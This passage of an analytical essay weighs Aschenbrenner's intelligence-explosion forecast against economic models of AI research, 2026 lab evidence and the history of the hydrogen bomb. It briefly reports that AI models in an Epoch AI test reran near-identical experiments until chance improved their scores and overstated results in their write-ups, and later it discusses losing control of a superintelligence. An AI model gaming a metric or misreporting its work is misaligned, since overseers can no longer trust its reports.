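A is the quality of the algorithms, K is compute for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The function F combines compute and labour into research effort, θ sets the overall scale, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how progress so far affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

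The most important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute inside F. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion needs only φ + λ to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion then needs φ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because human researchers alone could then have set one off.

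They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in the labs' mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. Their second model, which measured compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour can't replace such experiments at all.

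The second model also weakens one of Aschenbrenner's replies, that more efficient algorithms would let researchers run more experiments. Those algorithms would also make the largest models more capable, so if useful experiments have to keep pace with those models, a lab could run no more of these experiments than before.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

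Aschenbrenner's forecast needs only a tenfold speed-up, which doesn't require σ to exceed 1. Suppose that compute and labour start out equally important and that λ is 1. With unlimited researchers and no extra compute, Whitfill and Wu's formula allows research to go at most 2 times faster if σ is 0.5, and at most 16 times faster if σ is 0.8. A tenfold speed-up becomes possible when σ is just under 0.8. The range between the two published estimates therefore includes values of σ at which his forecast would fail and others at which it could succeed without an unlimited explosion.

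Later research has reduced uncertainty about diminishing returns more than about compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates of r, which compares the growth of automated research labour with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, which supports Aschenbrenner's view, though the data are limited. The review describes the evidence on compute as mixed. It concludes that productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

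*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies other things that could weaken the feedback, including a shortage of compute for training the next model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI research cheaper from those that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. Both matter for automating the last tasks, but the paper's model deliberately leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it can't be used to answer Bradbury.

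### What the labs found in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that in October the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed about 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI said people were still central to the work.

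Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to begin by making models run 10 or 100 times faster, which would multiply their own workforce. The agents were improving quickly overall, but their failures at inference show that they were still weak at some of the work he expects automated researchers to do first.

Google DeepMind sets thresholds for a model's ability to automate or accelerate AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both thresholds as not reached.

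The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more positive in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far from AI doing the research alone. Both statements could be true, because AI can help a lab a great deal without reaching the lab's thresholds. Calling it a major factor also doesn't show how large the speed-up was.

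*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could come up with a new idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

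Sol reached 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Its improvement also seemed to come from methods it had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until they got better scores by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results.

Newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training did better but still fell short of the human result. They had trouble carrying out a known idea, so a shortage of ideas can't fully explain the gap. One method is a small sample, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast. On this task, though, the models of 2026 were far less capable than the automated researchers Aschenbrenner describes.

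*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar pattern in two case studies. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find rapid gains in the skills needed for AI research, which they say are getting harder to measure.

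By December 2026, the agents were strong engineers with blind spots, which fits Aschenbrenner's description for 2026–27 quite well. The 1.5 to 2 times speed-up he expected to come with them is much less certain, because success rates on separate tasks don't measure the overall pace of research.

The best test would be a lab whose compute for experiments had stopped growing while AI took over its research. If algorithms there improved much faster than half an order of magnitude a year, that would be direct evidence for Aschenbrenner's mechanism. If AI did nearly all the work and the rate barely changed, Bradbury would probably be right about compute. Repeating Epoch AI's experiment with many unseen methods would be a cheaper way to test Newport's objection. The objection would be much weaker if agents regularly matched the human inventions, and stronger if they kept getting better at engineering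 but still found nothing new.

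## Whether the second step brings military advantage, and whether it can be declined

Aschenbrenner thinks that the first country with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over countries without it. He writes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. The United States had the hydrogen bomb about three years before the Soviet Union, but the Soviets then caught up, and the Cold War went on for more than three decades.

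### The lead that the hydrogen bomb gave

The first five countries to build atomic bombs all went on to build hydrogen bombs. The second date in the table is when each country first tested a two-stage weapon with a yield above one megaton. A two-stage weapon has a separate fusion stage, as in the Teller–Ulam design.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test above a megaton | Interval |
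|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 years |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 years |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 years |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 years |

Britain and China had each tried a two-stage device about six months earlier, with yields well below a megaton.

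The Soviet Union also tested RDS-6s in August 1953 and announced it as a hydrogen bomb. It had layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core, and ordinary explosives compressed the assembly. Because it had no separate fusion stage, its designers could not keep making it more powerful by adding fuel. The physicist Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judges that it was probably less powerful than Ivy King, an American fission bomb tested in 1952.

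A country can lose its lead between the two steps. France tested an atomic bomb more than four years before China did, but it tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb fourteen months after China. Aschenbrenner doesn't mention this case, but he fears a similar reversal. If China stole an American AGI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could start its own intelligence explosion, take fewer precautions and reach superintelligence first.

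The American lead in usable weapons was also shorter than three years. Officials expected to need about eighteen months after a successful Mike test to put hydrogen bombs into the stockpile. The United States tested a device that an aircraft could carry in Castle Bravo in March 1954, twenty months before the Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from a plane. York adds that a country typically needs several years to go from a working prototype to a large number of weapons. He thinks production capacity mattered much more than whether the first test came a few months earlier or later.

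Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, had given the United States less of an advantage than it hoped. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes a military study of May 1949 which concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American planners expected to lose most of Western Europe at first and to fight their way back as they had in 1944. The bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness.

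The hydrogen bomb made war more frightening for the countries that had it as well as for their enemies. By the time the United States had hydrogen bombs, the Soviets could retaliate with atomic ones. Winston Churchill read an account of the Mike test and wrote to President Eisenhower in March 1954 that four or five such bombs would kill several million people in London. According to Holloway, the leaders of all the nuclear powers understood by the mid-1950s that nuclear war was unacceptable, and each knew that the others understood this.

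Extra power also stopped being useful. In 1954, Teller proposed a bomb called Sundial with a yield of 10,000 megatons. It would have been nearly a thousand times as powerful as Mike, a slightly bigger jump than the one from the Hiroshima bomb to Mike. The United States never built it. American warheads later became less powerful as missiles became more accurate, and most now have yields well under a megaton. Smaller warheads also use their energy better. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield, so ten 1-megaton bombs can flatten more than twice the area of a single 10-megaton bomb.

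### Superintelligence as a source of weapons

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly calls superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Sundial is a poor precedent for this because it was a single very powerful weapon. A country with no use for a bigger explosion may still want better submarines, sensors and missile defences. This is a strong argument against expecting superintelligence to bring as little advantage as the hydrogen bomb did.

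Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that superintelligence might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could defeat its rivals in non-nuclear war, for example by crippling their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. With a "strategic monopoly", it could disable those weapons too.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. He notes that the coalition won the ground war against Iraq in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat can't show how much such a lead would help against a country that has them.

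He argues separately that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As a sign of what defences can already do, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried hydrogen bombs, about three would have got through. An attacker who wanted to be safe from retaliation would need a defence far better than 99%, and would have to be sure of it without a full rehearsal.

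York's point about producing bombs applies here too. A superintelligence might design a sensor network in a week, but someone would still have to build it and put it in the ocean. Cyberattacks need much less manufacturing, so they are the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to matter. Aschenbrenner mentions hacking for this reason. It is much less clear whether hacking alone could reliably disable a nuclear arsenal.

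A rival might also act before the other side succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any project that seems likely to give its owner a monopoly. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first.

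Nuclear history gives this theory limited support. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did neither, and all five countries in the table completed both steps. Secretly sabotaging a training run would be less dangerous than bombing a reactor, so governments might be more willing to do it. Still, judging by this record, they may tolerate a great deal before attacking a major power.

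### Hydrogen bombs in old war plans

Aschenbrenner refers to Daniel Ellsberg in his footnote about hydrogen bombs and unchanged war plans. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg recalls seeing estimates in 1961 that an American attack under the existing plans would kill about 600 million people. The estimates put roughly 100 million of those deaths in allied Western European countries, where fallout would drift.

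US war plans after the hydrogen bomb continued an earlier strategy. Holloway traces that strategy, a large atomic air offensive, back to 1948, when the United States had few bombs, all of them fission bombs. A plan to attack many cities at once became far more destructive when each bomb could destroy a whole city and its suburbs.

But the policy did change in October 1953, when Eisenhower adopted the New Look, a strategy that relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, partly because large conventional forces were expensive. The number of weapons rose from about 1,200 in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Some of what horrified Ellsberg had little to do with yield, such as plans that would have destroyed China even if it had taken no part in the war. So the footnote is partly right, but it leaves out the deliberate decision to depend on the new weapons to save money. Governments could decide to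 depend on AI for the same reason, and better war plans alone would not prevent that.

### Castle Bravo

The designers of Castle Bravo expected about 6 megatons, and the bomb released 15. They thought only the lithium-6 in its fuel would contribute to the explosion, but the lithium-7 also produced tritium, which fused and more than doubled the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The earlier Mike test had released more than 10 megatons, when officials had expected about 5.

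In *Which Future?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) uses Bravo as a warning about superintelligence. (He calls it the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, but Mike came first.) He thinks nature contains dangerous possibilities that even excellent scientists overlook, and that superintelligence would find them much faster than institutions could prepare defences. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity. He sees an AI escaping human control as a special case of this problem, and thinks an obedient AI could still help people discover such a technology.

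Bravo is good evidence that experts can misjudge a new technology even after a successful test, but it doesn't show that recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen himself recalls that physicists checked in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. He also accepts that a few examples rarely change anyone's intuitions about how vulnerable the world is.

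The accident damaged the United States' position abroad. According to Galison and Bernstein, protests after the test led Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to consider a moratorium on testing. Eisenhower complained in May 1954 that the world thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The military chiefs, the secretary of defense and Lewis Strauss, by then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, all opposed a halt, and in June Eisenhower reluctantly gave way.

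### The proposal to postpone Ivy Mike

By 1954, a moratorium could only have limited a weapon that already existed. Two years earlier, a State Department panel on disarmament had proposed postponing the first test, Mike, and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and its members included Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA.

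The panel thought that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the weapon was possible and push them to work harder. It also doubted that hydrogen bombs would help the United States if both sides had them, because America and its allies had more large cities to lose and the Soviets could get more destruction from their scarce fissile material in hydrogen bombs. A ban would need no inspectors on Soviet soil, because each country could detect the other's tests from outside. If the Soviets cheated, the United States would still have a large lead in atomic bombs.

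Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought the Soviets would use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it with a test of their own. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from a distance. He hoped that American hydrogen bombs might instead frighten the Soviets into disarmament. In October 1952, Secretary of State Acheson and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett dismissed the proposal, which Truman never saw, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers.

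### Was there a chance to stop?

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later President Kennedy's national security adviser, returned to the question in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. He thought Truman had chosen correctly in 1950 between the options he was given, to build the bomb or to renounce it unilaterally. But nobody had offered Truman a third option, a mutual ban on tests. Fermi and Rabi's 1949 minority statement contained the essential idea, and Bundy found no record that anyone had asked them to develop it. He blamed secrecy, narrow staff work, personal hostility and, above all, the general distrust of the Soviet Union.

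A test ban would have been useful only before the first test. It would have allowed theoretical work, so neither country would have had to trust the other to stop thinking about the bomb. Bundy was careful not to say that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that it would have lasted. He had found no sign that the Soviets hesitated to build the weapon.

York defended the riskier course of holding back unilaterally. He imagined that the United States had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice, continued to improve its fission bombs, and started a hydrogen bomb programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. In what he called the "worst plausible" case, the Soviets would still have tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. He estimated that the Americans would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956, helped by better computers and experience with boosted fission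 bombs. Until then, Ivy King and the large stock of atomic bombs would have been enough to deter an attack.

He thought a longer Soviet delay was more likely, because Soviet scientists had learned from Mike that a better design existed, and Mike's fallout may have helped them find it. The point about fallout now looks weak, since Soviet scientists probably lacked the equipment to learn much from the debris. The first point is still reasonable, because knowing that something can be done is a strong reason to keep looking for a way to do it.

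The best evidence against a missed chance comes from the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both RDS-6s and the Soviet bomb of 1955. He wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead in either case. A joint ban with detectable violations would have differed from restraint by one side, but it would have required the Soviets to give up RDS-6s, which they tested only nine months after Mike.

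Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. His successors were more openly afraid of nuclear war, and the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in March 1954 that a new world war would mean the end of civilization. York hoped that a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev could negotiate, but he gave this "much less than an even chance", which seems about right. The United States could probably have tried holding back without endangering its security, as York argued, but the Soviets would probably have built the bomb anyway.

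### A ban on superintelligence

None of these writers was discussing AI, but a recent AI proposal is similar in structure to the General Advisory Committee's 1949 advice to build more atomic bombs and no hydrogen bombs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

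The committee's line was easier to draw than one for AI, because even a boosted fission bomb is clearly different from a weapon whose explosive power has no limit. AI systems may pass from ordinary usefulness to superintelligence by many small improvements, so a law would have to forbid some systems before they were dangerous. The "precursor" clause is an attempt to do this, but it could also ban useful AI. Casar's narrower proposal is closer to Bundy's test ban because it targets the step itself, but companies already use AI in their research, and someone would have to decide how much of that use to allow.

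Aschenbrenner thinks an international agreement would be unstable. He argues that the arms control treaties of the 1980s worked because each side kept thousands of weapons and would have gained little by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI gave a country a decisive advantage, it could gain far more by cheating. Nitze made much the same objection in 1952. But the argument depends on such a short lead being decisive. If nuclear deterrence would survive it, a secret violation would be less tempting and less dangerous.

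The step to superintelligence would be harder to detect than the hydrogen bomb was in 1952. Nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and an explosion of several megatons is difficult to hide. An AI developer needs no such public test. Large data centres are visible and use a great deal of power, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling AI chips to controlling uranium. But better algorithms could make the same chips far more capable, and Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the most important algorithms in an hour's call. Inspectors could therefore count the chips in a building and still not know how close its owner was to superintelligence.

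Declining superintelligence would also mean giving up much more money. The scientists of 1949 knew of no peaceful use for the hydrogen bomb, while companies expect superintelligence to bring new medicines and enormous profits. Truman could have postponed the Mike test with an order to a government agency. A president today would have to restrain several private companies, probably through a new law, and then persuade other countries to restrain theirs. However, the public can debate superintelligence before that decision is made. Truman decided before there was any real public debate, and Bundy thought this secrecy was partly why nobody had examined a test ban.

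The strongest reason for restraint is that a country might lose control of a superintelligence it built, a risk that had no counterpart in 1949. A hydrogen bomb could surprise its designers, as Bravo did, but it could not pursue aims of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a country that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger every country, including itself. Truman reasoned that if the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, the United States had no choice but to build it too. That reasoning fails for superintelligence if whichever country builds it first is likely to lose control of it, because being first would then not protect that country.

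Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is serious but thinks it makes a lead more valuable. He argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could slow down for six months at a critical point, and once its victory was clear, it could offer its rivals safety rules and a share of the benefits. This plan requires a government to slow down while it is ahead, just when its rivals have most reason to hurry. In 1952 the United States was ahead and its advisers said it could safely delay the Mike test, but the government held the test on schedule.
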